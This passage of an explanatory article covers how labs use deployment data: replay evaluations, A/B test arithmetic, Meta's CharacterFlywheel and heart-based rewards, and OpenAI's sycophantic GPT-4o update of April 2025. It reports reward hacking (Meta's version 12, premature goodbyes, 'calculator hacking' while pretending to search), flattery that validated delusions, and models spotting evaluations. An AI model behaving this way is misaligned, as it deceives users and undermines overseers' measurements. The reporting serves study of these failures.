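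OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or as about 7. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) also compares replay with OpenAI's usual evaluation, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where a behaviour's true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the usual evaluation did so 7 times.

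For GPT-5.4, replay was about as accurate overall as simply assuming that each rate would stay the same, because many rates barely moved. Replay was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates did change. But it greatly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of their large errors on differences between the replay system and the live product, which engineers can reduce.

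Models are also less likely to detect a test when it replays real conversations than when it uses invented ones. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 99% or more of the standard tests. A model is therefore less likely to behave well in replay only because it has detected a test.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Although nobody trains on the replies, the researchers used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded Enterprise and API traffic, so the work of a business customer such as a bank is missing from these evaluations as well as from the training data.

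OpenAI replayed about 120,000 of its own employees' coding-agent sessions to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. It couldn't run an untested agent on live systems, so it used another model to simulate the tools' responses. Given a copy of the code and records of earlier tool use, the simulation became realistic enough that a model asked to pick out the real session was right only about half the time. A smaller lab could do the same, but it would need longer to collect the sessions. If 100 employees each ran ten agent sessions a day, they would need 120 working days to produce as many.

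### How much traffic an A/B test needs

A lab can use replay to estimate how often a model misbehaves, but not to find out whether people prefer the new version, because the users in old conversations never saw it. The lab needs an A/B test to find that out, and the amount of traffic the test requires depends heavily on what the lab measures.

Suppose a share p of answers gets a certain reaction, and the lab collects n answers from each version. Chance alone will make the two observed shares differ, with a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). By convention, experimenters accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and want 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. This requires d to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the first condition plus 0.84 for the second). Solving for n gives a factor of 2 × 2.8², or about 16:

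n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d²

The table shows this for a rare reaction, such as a "love" button, and a common one, such as keeping suggested code. A 9.7% rise in the rare reaction is a realistic target, since Meta has measured effects of about that size in live tests of its chatbots.

| | Rare reaction | Common reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that get it now (p) | 0.1% | 30% |
| Relative rise to detect | 9.7% | 2% |
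| Absolute rise (d) | 0.0097 percentage points | 0.6 percentage points |
| Answers needed per version (n) | 1.7 million | 93,000 |
| Time at 10 million answers a day per version | 4 hours | 13 minutes |
| Time at 10,000 answers a day per version | 170 days | 9 days |

Because the formula divides by d², an improvement half as large takes four times as many answers to detect. In practice, a large service would still run either test for a week or so, since people use these products differently at weekends. Its main advantage is that it can run many tests at once. In a week, its traffic in the example would be enough for about 40 separate tests of the rare reaction, while the small service would need 170 days to complete one.

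The arithmetic also helps explain why Anthropic struggled to detect misrouted requests in August 2025. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 10% of misrouted ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall complaint rate would rise only from 1% to 1.07%. The large service could detect that rise with less than an hour's traffic, by comparing about 300,000 answers from each of two randomly assigned groups. But when all users are exposed to the fault, the lab can only compare this week with last week, and complaint rates can easily change by a relative 7% for other reasons. High traffic is much more useful when a randomly chosen group of users stays on the old version.

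All these figures are based on treating every answer as independent, but one user's reactions to different answers are correlated. Some people, for example, never press "love", however good the answers are. If each user receives m answers and the correlation between one user's reactions is ρ, the lab has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 answers per user and a correlation of 0.05, the lab needs 3.3 million answers instead of 1.7 million.

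This hurts a small lab most, because a longer test mostly brings in more answers from the same people. Suppose 1,000 people use each version and each receive ten answers a day. With the same correlation, their reactions can't provide more information than 1,000 / 0.05 = 20,000 independent answers, however long the test lasts. The lab then couldn't detect the 2% rise that seemed to take nine days, though it could detect a 5% rise in about six days. It could detect smaller rises by assigning versions per conversation instead of per person, so that each user's reactions to the two versions can be compared, but then nobody would use the new version continuously for long.

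Even a very large A/B test can mislead a lab if users like a flaw in the new version. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had done well in A/B tests but flattered people excessively.

### What a small lab can still measure

A small lab can learn much more from each observation by showing a knowledgeable person two answers to the same request. If experts truly prefer the new version 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons are enough to distinguish this from an even split with the same 80% power. Ten experts could make them in a day or two, although 20 judgments from one person provide somewhat less information than 20 from different people. This is a practical way to choose between two checkpoints, but it won't reveal a small improvement, because detecting a 51% preference would take nearly 20,000 comparisons.

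The lab can also reuse the same real tasks to test each new version. Anthropic's *Evals for Taste* (2026), a conference session by Jiri De Jonghe, describes a set of tests for a slide-making agent, built from real users' projects. The tests gave results on quality, cost and speed within six hours of each change to the model. Cursor similarly draws its internal test set, CursorBench, from real coding sessions. A lab can test many versions of a model on a few hundred projects that customers agree to share, whereas each A/B test needs fresh traffic.

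One expert can detect a drop in quality if the product keeps good records. During the 2026 decline, Claude Code user Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of the product's session files, containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, she found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first towards editing it straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms in the two match closely. She didn't need data from millions of users to see the change, because the signals she used appear at nearly every step of an agent's work.

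Early-access partners, companies that try a model before its release, can provide similar detail. A lab can ask them to keep complete records and to say whether the finished work was any good, which it can seldom learn from API traffic. Ten partners that do accounting work may teach a lab more about accounting software than a million people asking for holiday plans. But early-access partners tend to be patient and technically skilled, so their feedback is a poor guide to what confuses other users.

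For ordinary chat, public data can partly replace private traffic. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users shared in return for free use of ChatGPT. When Williams and colleagues replayed these instead of recent private conversations, their average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. But Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found errors about 37 times larger for the kinds of failure most connected with agents, which old chats hardly contain. A new lab can therefore learn a fair amount about how its chatbot will behave from public conversations, but to learn how an agent will behave, it needs staff or partners who will use the agent in their work.

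## Training on customers' prompts with paid judges

A lab that knows what customers dislike about a model still has to change the model's weights. One way is to collect customers' prompts and pay trained people to judge the model's answers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. This is slow because somebody has to read every pair of answers, but the lab decides what counts as a good answer and can check the judges' work. Meta has published an unusually full record of doing this repeatedly on a live product.

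### How one round works

Meta offers AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that people chat with mainly for companionship and fun. Between January 2024 and April 2025, it developed 15 versions of the model behind them, which has 70 billion weights and is based on Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta calls the process CharacterFlywheel and described it in March 2026.

A round starts with a sample of recent conversations, some from the public and some from Meta's staff and testers. Software removes unsafe chats and identifying details before anyone judges the rest. This filtering is difficult. Fortune (2025) reported that contractors reviewing chats with Meta's AI saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and found unredacted data more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies.

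Annotators then compare two answers to the same message and choose the better one. In the static form of the task, the conversation is fixed. In the interactive form, they chat with the model and choose between two answers at every turn. Meta trains reward models on these choices.

The reward models first help produce examples for the chat model to imitate. In this step, called *rejection sampling*, a model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and Meta keeps the best one if its score is above a threshold. Some of the candidate answers come from a model with 405 billion weights, which Meta trains in the same way but doesn't deploy because it is less efficient to run. Part of the improvement is therefore distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

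After small fixes for urgent safety and style problems, the model goes through RL, writing new answers for the reward model to score. If the new version passes offline tests, Meta runs a seven-day live A/B test against the old version, usually with 10% of traffic on each. Conversations with the new version then supply prompts for the next round. After the public launch in July 2024, releases came 19 to 41 days apart.

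### From choices to scores

Reward-model training lowers −log P, where P is the predicted chance of the choice the judge made. Averaged over all comparisons, this is the pairwise preference *loss*:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) )

Here x is the conversation up to the user's latest message, y_w is the answer the judge chose (the winner) and y_l is the answer the judge rejected (the loser). The reward model has weights θ and gives an answer the score r_θ. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the gap between the scores into P. The sum runs over all N comparisons.

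A comparison adds 0.13 to the sum if the reward model puts the winner 2 points ahead, and 2.13 if it puts the winner 2 points behind. Training pushes the scores about seven times as hard in the second case, so it concentrates on the comparisons that the model gets wrong. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier chat model, used this loss but subtracted a margin from the gap when judges had a strong preference, so the reward model had to put the winner further ahead to reach the same loss.

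The formula contains only differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 points to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so a low score doesn't mean that a prompt is difficult. This was a problem when Meta wanted to train on prompts that its model handled badly. Longer conversations tended to get lower scores, and choosing prompts by their average score produced about four times too many role-play and romantic chats. Meta switched to prompts whose answers varied most in score, since a wide spread suggests that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly.

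Judges also disagree with each other, especially about whether a chat is engaging. Meta had three annotators judge each pair in one set of user conversations. When it tested a reward model against one annotator's choice per pair, training seemed to help little, raising accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the same training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0%. Training only on unanimous pairs did no better, reaching 70.9%. For this kind of task, a lab can apparently train on single judgments and buy the more expensive triple judgments only for testing. Meta warns that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

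### Fifteen versions of a chatbot

Meta judged its live tests by two measures of engagement. *Breadth* is the share of days in the test week on which a user chats, averaged over everyone in the group. *Depth* is how much users chat, for example how many messages they send, counting only those who chat. If a new version led many casual users to send a single message, it would raise breadth and could lower depth.

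The table shows the eight versions Meta released after the launch. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The last two columns give the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's answer above the old version's.

| Version | Release | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Reward-model win rate, user traffic | Reward-model win rate, internal traffic |
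|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19 August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | 11 September | +1.7%* | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | 30 September | +2.1%* | +3.8%* | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | 25 October | +4.5%* | +18.2%* | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | 25 November | +0.05% | −2.9%* | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | 5 January 2025 | +2.1%* | +19.4%* | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | 14 February | +8.8%* | +11.2%* | 68.1% | 57.3% |
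| 15 | 25 March | +0.4% | +5.0%* | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta counts seven of the eight versions as improvements, including version 8, but the evidence for that one is weak because its breadth fell slightly and its gain in depth could easily be chance. Four versions clearly improved both measures, and versions 9 and 15 each clearly improved one. The best results, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions.

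Some of the gains came from new picture features. Version 9 was the first to let the public ask characters for pictures, and Meta credits that feature with the version's entire 1.7% rise in breadth. In version 10 the model began to add pictures without being asked, which Meta calls the main driver of engagement in that release. The biggest gains in depth came later, in versions 11 and 13, so new picture features can't explain all of the gains.

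If every change had lasted and built on the one before, the eight versions together would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. But a week is too short to tell whether people keep chatting more once the novelty wears off, and Meta says that model updates don't account for all the growth it saw over the period. A safer conclusion is that the process produced a new version about once a month, that people usually used the new version more in its first week, and that the gains had not obviously run out after eight rounds.

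### Why last month's data goes stale

Meta also tested whether the prompts need to be recent. It trained two copies of one checkpoint with RL, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In an A/B test, the model trained on the recent prompts did better by 10.6% in depth and 1.6% in breadth. The difference in depth is about as large as version 14's entire gain. Meta got nearly as large an improvement in breadth (1.52%) from a change to its RL method that needed no new data.

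People's interests probably don't change much in a few months, but a prompt in this kind of training is the whole conversation, including the model's own earlier answers, which strongly influence its later ones. In one experiment, Meta removed every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so emojis could no longer earn a reward. The chat model's answers still went from an average of 0.2 emojis to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because it copied the style of earlier turns. Old conversations are full of an old model's habits, and users may rarely have such conversations with the new model. Fresh conversations can entrench the current model's bad habits through the same copying, so Meta also cleans up the prompts before training on them.

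Reward models become outdated too. Meta trained one on comparisons up to 23 September 2024. It agreed with the judges on 72.5% of static comparisons from that September batch, but on only 57.2% from the batch of 18 October. A reward model whose training data included the October batch scored 72.1% on that batch. Guessing would score 50%, so the older model lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing in less than four weeks. On interactive chats, the older model scored 50.3%, about the same as guessing.

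The October batch may also have differed in topics or annotators, so the drop may not be due only to changes in the chat model. But there is good reason to expect a drop as the chat model changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model can usually only approximate people's taste, and that training finds the best approximation for the answers in its training data. As the chat model learns, it writes different answers, for which a different approximation would be better. Even unlimited comparisons of the old answers wouldn't solve this.

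Old comparisons can still be useful alongside new ones. Meta kept adding batches to the same pool, and its December reward model scored 74.2% on the September comparisons, slightly better than the September model had. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of the process with small open models, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Pooling comparisons across rounds worked best.

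*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the opposite approach for its image-reading models, using only recent batches of comparisons and dropping those made with a model that had since changed too much. The training method may explain the difference. The image-reading models learned directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so old answers had a more immediate effect on them.

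### What went wrong with version 12

Version 12 was the only version that clearly reduced engagement, yet on user traffic the reward model scored its answers above the old version's 70.7% of the time, the highest rate of any release. On internal traffic the rate was only 43.7%, so by that measure version 12 was worse than the old version. Customers' behavior seems to fit the internal result better, since breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

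According to Meta, RL had pushed the model towards kinds of answer on which the reward model had little evidence and gave unreliable scores. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing what the score is meant to measure. The reward model is vulnerable because, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* explains, it compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, format and the annotator's taste into a single number. A chat model can raise that number through whichever of these is easiest to exaggerate.

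Meta then limited how far it would trust the score. It now aims for a reward-model win rate of about 60%, with a ceiling of 65%, and treats a large gap between user and internal traffic as a warning. It also decided not to use predictions of users' thumbs-ups directly as a reward in RL, because biases in who presses the button and when make those predictions easy to exploit.

Meta says that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the ceiling, but in its own results version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth, had a rate of 68.1% on user traffic. Meta may have been applying the ceiling to a second reward model, which is given both answers at once and produced a rate of 64.0% for version 14. The same model had produced 66.8% for the failed version 12, so the two versions were close on this measure as well. The gap between user and internal traffic distinguishes them much better, at 27 percentage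 points for version 12 and 11 for version 14. With only one clear failure to base it on, the exact ceiling is little more than a rule of thumb.

A lab can calculate both win rates before any customer sees the new version, so a small lab could use the same warning sign. But a small lab would find it harder to learn how large a gap matters, because Meta learned that from a live test. Collecting fresh comparisons helps but may not remove the problem. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, reward models became harder to exploit with each round, but some exploitation remained after four rounds, and most methods gained little after the third.

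### More engaging, but not clearly more capable

CharacterFlywheel succeeded by Meta's chosen measure, engagement, but engagement is a narrow measure of quality even for a product. People may send more messages because they enjoy a conversation, or because the character misunderstood them the first time. Engagement is an even worse measure of general capability, which Meta assessed separately with public tests.

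| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Version 7 (July 2024) | Version 8 (August 2024) | Version 14 (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6 | 79.5 | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 68.0 | 50.5 | 55.4 | 58.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 46.7 | 39.3 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 86.0 | 66.6 | 70.0 | 55.8 |

Version 7, the last before the launch, scored lower than its base model on all four tests, and far lower in mathematics. Public traffic can't have caused much of that drop, because Meta had so far run only small experiments on the public. From version 8 to version 14, when public traffic was plentiful, three of the scores rose a little and programming fell by 14 points. Meta was also mixing Llama 3.1's original training data back in to protect these abilities, so even the small rises may have had nothing to do with customers'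 prompts. After six months of training on what people say to chatbot characters, the model was still no better at mathematics than its base model.

Greater capability doesn't reliably make a model much better liked, either. For *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected conversations in which users of a large Chinese assistant had disliked its answer, and had 26 leading models answer instead. A reward model trained on real users' reactions rated the new answers. Among the 16 models they used to study progress over time, newer ones tended to do better, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.52, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.85. Although Claude Opus 4.7 was especially strong at coding, the reward model rated its answers satisfactory 44.5% of the time, compared with 49.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

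Both results come from casual chat and may not hold for difficult programming requests judged by expert programmers.

### Judges who are not the customer

Paid judges have to guess what somebody else wanted, and they judge some qualities more reliably than others. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) studied people who rated chats they had not taken part in by reading the transcripts. When the researchers combined several people's ratings, those for accuracy, usefulness and satisfaction were moderately reliable, but those for how human the system seemed or how much rapport it built were much less so. This is a problem for companies that sell chatbot characters, because rapport is much of their product.

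AI judges have a related weakness in recognising answers that users dislike. On a balanced set of liked and disliked answers, Hong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised 89.1% of the liked ones but only 61.5% of the disliked ones. It was still the most accurate overall of the models they hadn't specially trained. Users had often disliked an answer for being wordy or insensitive, which is harder to detect than a factual mistake.

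A business can reduce the guesswork by having judges work on cases they already know. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb did this with an assistant that drafts replies for its customer-support staff. Previously, annotators worked through old records in spreadsheets, and each model update took three months. Then 40 support workers compared two drafts while handling real cases, about 11 a day each, and updates took weeks. The agreement score, which measures how well the stated preferences matched the replies customers received, rose from 0.635 to 0.832.

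The models' helpfulness also rose, from 0.658 to 0.691 with the old kind of data and to 0.713 with the new. The comparison somewhat favours the new data, because Zhao and colleagues tested both on cases from the live process. Workers could do most of the judging after replying to the customer without becoming less reliable, but they were better at noting which information the assistant had lacked when they did it on the spot. This method needs a working support desk, but a company far smaller than Meta could manage 40 people and some 5,000 cases.

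### How much of this needed customers?

Meta's published comparison is between fresh and old public traffic, so it doesn't show how well fresh chats with paid people would have worked. There was also no similar lab without users to compare Meta with. The best clue in Meta's own record is how much the model improved before launch. Between April and July 2024, the share of comparisons in which human judges chose it over OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 37.4% to 46.2%. From version 2 in March to version 7 in July, the share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 7.5%. Meta achieved this mostly with internal chats and paid judges, although it had tested three of the versions on small groups of users.

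*Llama 2* comes closer to showing the process without customers. Annotators wrote prompts and chose between two answers to each, and Meta collected their choices in weekly batches until it had more than a million. Its researchers had already noticed that reward models quickly become less accurate as the chat model changes, so they gathered new comparisons with the latest version before each round of training. Anthropic had also run repeated rounds for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), using several snapshots of the model at once to keep the answers varied. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that crowdworkers chatted with the new models in both projects, typically every week. A lab can therefore collect comparisons on its latest model without customers if it can afford to pay enough people.

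An inference business may need fewer judges' choices than Meta used. In the Google DeepMind report *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues updated both the reward model and the chat model after every 64 choices instead of collecting all the choices first. The chat model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge saw the pair for which 100 slightly different versions of the reward model disagreed most about which answer was likely to be chosen. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000. The judge was a reward model trained on human feedback, and it also measured the results, so the reduction could be smaller with human judges, who are less consistent.

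Labs can also have models do some of the judging. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people carefully labelled a limited set of comparisons, and language models used those labels as a guide to label many more. The process then searched for more pairs like those the reward model had got wrong. Techniques like these reduce the value of simply having more data.

Customers can still reveal faults that nobody was looking for. In live traffic, Meta found that its characters often answered Hindi speakers in English, partly because the reward model was biased towards English answers. Meta built new examples and comparisons from those conversations, and the failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. Hindi-speaking annotators could have found the same fault quickly, but only if Meta had thought to hire them to look for it.

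## Using customers' reactions as the training signal

Customers know what they wanted, so a lab that trains on their reactions doesn't have to pay judges to guess. The lab can use button presses, such as a thumbs-up or a heart, or whatever the customer writes next. Button presses are easier to turn into a reward, and both Meta and OpenAI have tried this, with unwanted side effects.

### From a heart to a reward

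Users of Meta's assistant, Meta AI, can press and hold an answer to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on these hearts. The researchers collected one million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the model's answer and a label for whether the user gave a heart. Only about 0.1% of answers get one, so a random sample of that size would have contained about 1,000 hearts. The researchers oversampled answers with hearts until these made up 10% of the examples.

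They then trained a reward model with 8 billion weights to predict the chance of a heart. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, give the loss for this kind of predictor, which Meta also built for its chatbot characters. Averaged over N examples, it is

L = −(1/N) Σ [ s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p) ], where p = σ(u(x, y))

Here x is the conversation, y is the answer, and s is 1 if the user reacted and 0 if not. The reward model gives the answer a raw score u, and σ turns u into a probability p, as in the loss for paired comparisons. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what the user did. If the model predicts a 10% chance of a heart, the example adds 2.30 to the sum when the user gives one and 0.11 when the user doesn't.

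Meta made hearts a hundred times more common in the training data than in real life, so p is far too high as a forecast. A predicted chance of 50% corresponds to about 0.9% on the live service. Correcting p doesn't change the order of the answers, so the error doesn't matter when choosing between them.

A more serious worry is that users don't compare two answers. One user gives a heart to a poem and another ignores a tax calculation, and the reward model has to infer how much each reaction depended on the answer. Han and colleagues estimated how much accuracy is lost without comparisons by removing one answer from each pair in a public dataset. A reward model trained on the remaining single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. But the labels in that experiment came from people who had been asked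 to judge helpfulness, and users who press a heart may be reacting to something else.

### What the hearts did to Meta AI

Meta checked the predictions before training on them. Han and colleagues had ten earlier versions of the chat model answer the same 10,000 prompts and calculated each version's average predicted chance of a heart. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that Meta had measured in live A/B tests. A lab could therefore use such predictions to reject versions that users would like less, before any user saw them. Ten versions is a small sample, though, and Meta hadn't trained any of them to attract hearts. Han and colleagues also warn that slower signals, such as whether a user is still active weeks later, are much harder to predict.

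Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used rewards for helpfulness and safety, learned from paid judges and weighted at 0.7 and 0.3. They differed in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Meta tested each version on about a million live prompts.

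| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| 95% confidence interval | – | +0.7% to +18.7% | +18.7% to +37.4% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is convincing, but the moderate version's 9.7% rise is less so. Han and colleagues calculated the intervals as if every prompt were independent, although Meta had assigned versions by user. If each user's reactions were even modestly correlated, the interval for the 9.7% rise would widen enough to include zero.

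Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness as about 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. The 0.25 gap between the baseline and the aggressive version means that a judge would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, a noticeable but limited loss.

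Meta AI mostly became more cheerful. Its answers stayed about the same length but had more exclamation marks. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so the researchers expected it to improve only tone and style.

Training on hearts also taught the model to say goodbye. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive one sometimes said goodbye at every turn while the user was continuing the conversation. The way Meta combined the rewards may have made this easier. Each reward model scored only answers to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model couldn't penalize a premature goodbye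 on the prompts where hearts counted. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, but they didn't test this.

Meta had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with users returning. Users whose share of hearted answers on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This may only be because people who enjoy the product both press hearts and return. Even if hearts did cause people to return, the aggressive version raised the heart rate by 0.028 percentage points, which at the same rate would improve the odds of returning by about 0.02%.

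### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a similar problem on a much larger scale. In the year after it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT. It rolled out another on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

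The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past chats, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Adding a reward can do this even if nobody lowers the existing weights. In Meta's baseline, helpfulness and safety had all the weight, but their share fell to 77% (1 / 1.3) once Meta gave hearts a weight of 0.3.

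OpenAI's reviewers had three main kinds of evidence about how the new model behaved:

- Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

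OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that the measurements favoured. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a weak check on this change because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If training on thumbs ratings teaches a model to flatter people into pressing thumbs-up, a test that counts those ratings will make the flattery look like an improvement.

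Customers' reactions had helped to cause the mistake, but their early use and feedback also helped OpenAI see by Sunday, after two days of monitoring, that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's two accounts differ a little in emphasis. In the shorter, earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later one, it attributes the flattery to the combined changes and calls this an early assessment. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from that reward.

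OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with personality, deception or reliability, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give expert testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These measures didn't prevent every strange reward, since the one that taught ChatGPT to mention goblins came later. But they made releases depend somewhat less on how many users were satisfied and more on the judgment of a few experienced people, whom a lab with no customers can also hire.

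### Why people press the button

Meta's team for chatbot characters built predictors for hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. It later ruled out using reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues found four reasons why an answer with a high predicted reaction may not be good.

**Reactions come late.** Suppose a user asks for a birthday message and the character asks whose birthday it is. The user then gets the message and presses thumbs-up, but the useful question gets no reaction. A predictor trained on such chats scores long, immediate answers higher than questions, which may also be why Meta AI asked fewer questions.

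People often end a chat with thanks and good wishes, so the predictor learns to favour pleasantries and flattery. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT.

**Some tasks attract more praise than others.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs greatly between tasks such as romantic role-play and requests for pictures. A predictor can therefore lower its loss by recognising the task, without learning anything about the quality of the answer. This does little direct harm when training compares several answers to one prompt, because the task shifts all their scores equally. But it makes the predictor look better at judging answers than it is.

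**Earlier turns affect the reaction.** A user who has enjoyed a conversation for half an hour may press thumbs-up on a dull answer. The predictor then gives too much weight to the mood of the conversation and too little to the latest reply.

Meta still uses two of the predictors, those for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation, to help rank candidate answers in rejection sampling. This is safer than RL because the model doesn't keep writing new answers that exploit the predictors' mistakes.

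Better statistics could reduce these four biases, but users may also sincerely like answers that are bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for chats with Claude that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to let Claude make their moral judgments and personal decisions. In one common pattern, Claude confirmed a user's suspicions of persecution. Among chats with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk of these harms got a thumbs-up more often than average.

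Such chats are more common on some topics than others. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Hearts at Meta were also concentrated in emotional conversations, so customers may press feedback buttons most often in the conversations where their reactions are least reliable. Paid judges don't fully solve this problem. Sharma and colleagues found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the riskier ones higher.

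### Learning from the next message

A lab can learn much more from a message like "Daylight saving time is still broken" than from a thumbs-down. Such messages are common. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model classify the user messages in WildChat. In about 26.5% of them, the user tried the same request again and gave some feedback, while only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were repeat attempts with feedback.

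The simplest way to use customers' reactions is to sort answers into praised and criticised. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) used a language model to extract 173,859 pieces of feedback from a million conversations, with about 15 complaints for every piece of praise. But when the model was checked against hand-labelled chats, only 43% of what it extracted was feedback, and it missed 42% of the actual feedback.

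After three small models were trained on 8,448 praised answers, a human judge preferred their answers to the original models' 69% to 81.5% of the time. But the original models had only been pretrained, so almost any collection of decent chat answers would probably have helped. The experiment shows that the extracted data was usable, but not how much the praise added beyond the answers themselves.

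*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports a stricter comparison. The researchers took conversations in which users had complained and had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of better answers, one from the original request alone and one with the complaint also shown. They then trained two older open models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate each set. If complaints contain useful information, the second set should make better training data. The table gives their results for WildChat on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, a harder set of real users' requests.

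| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
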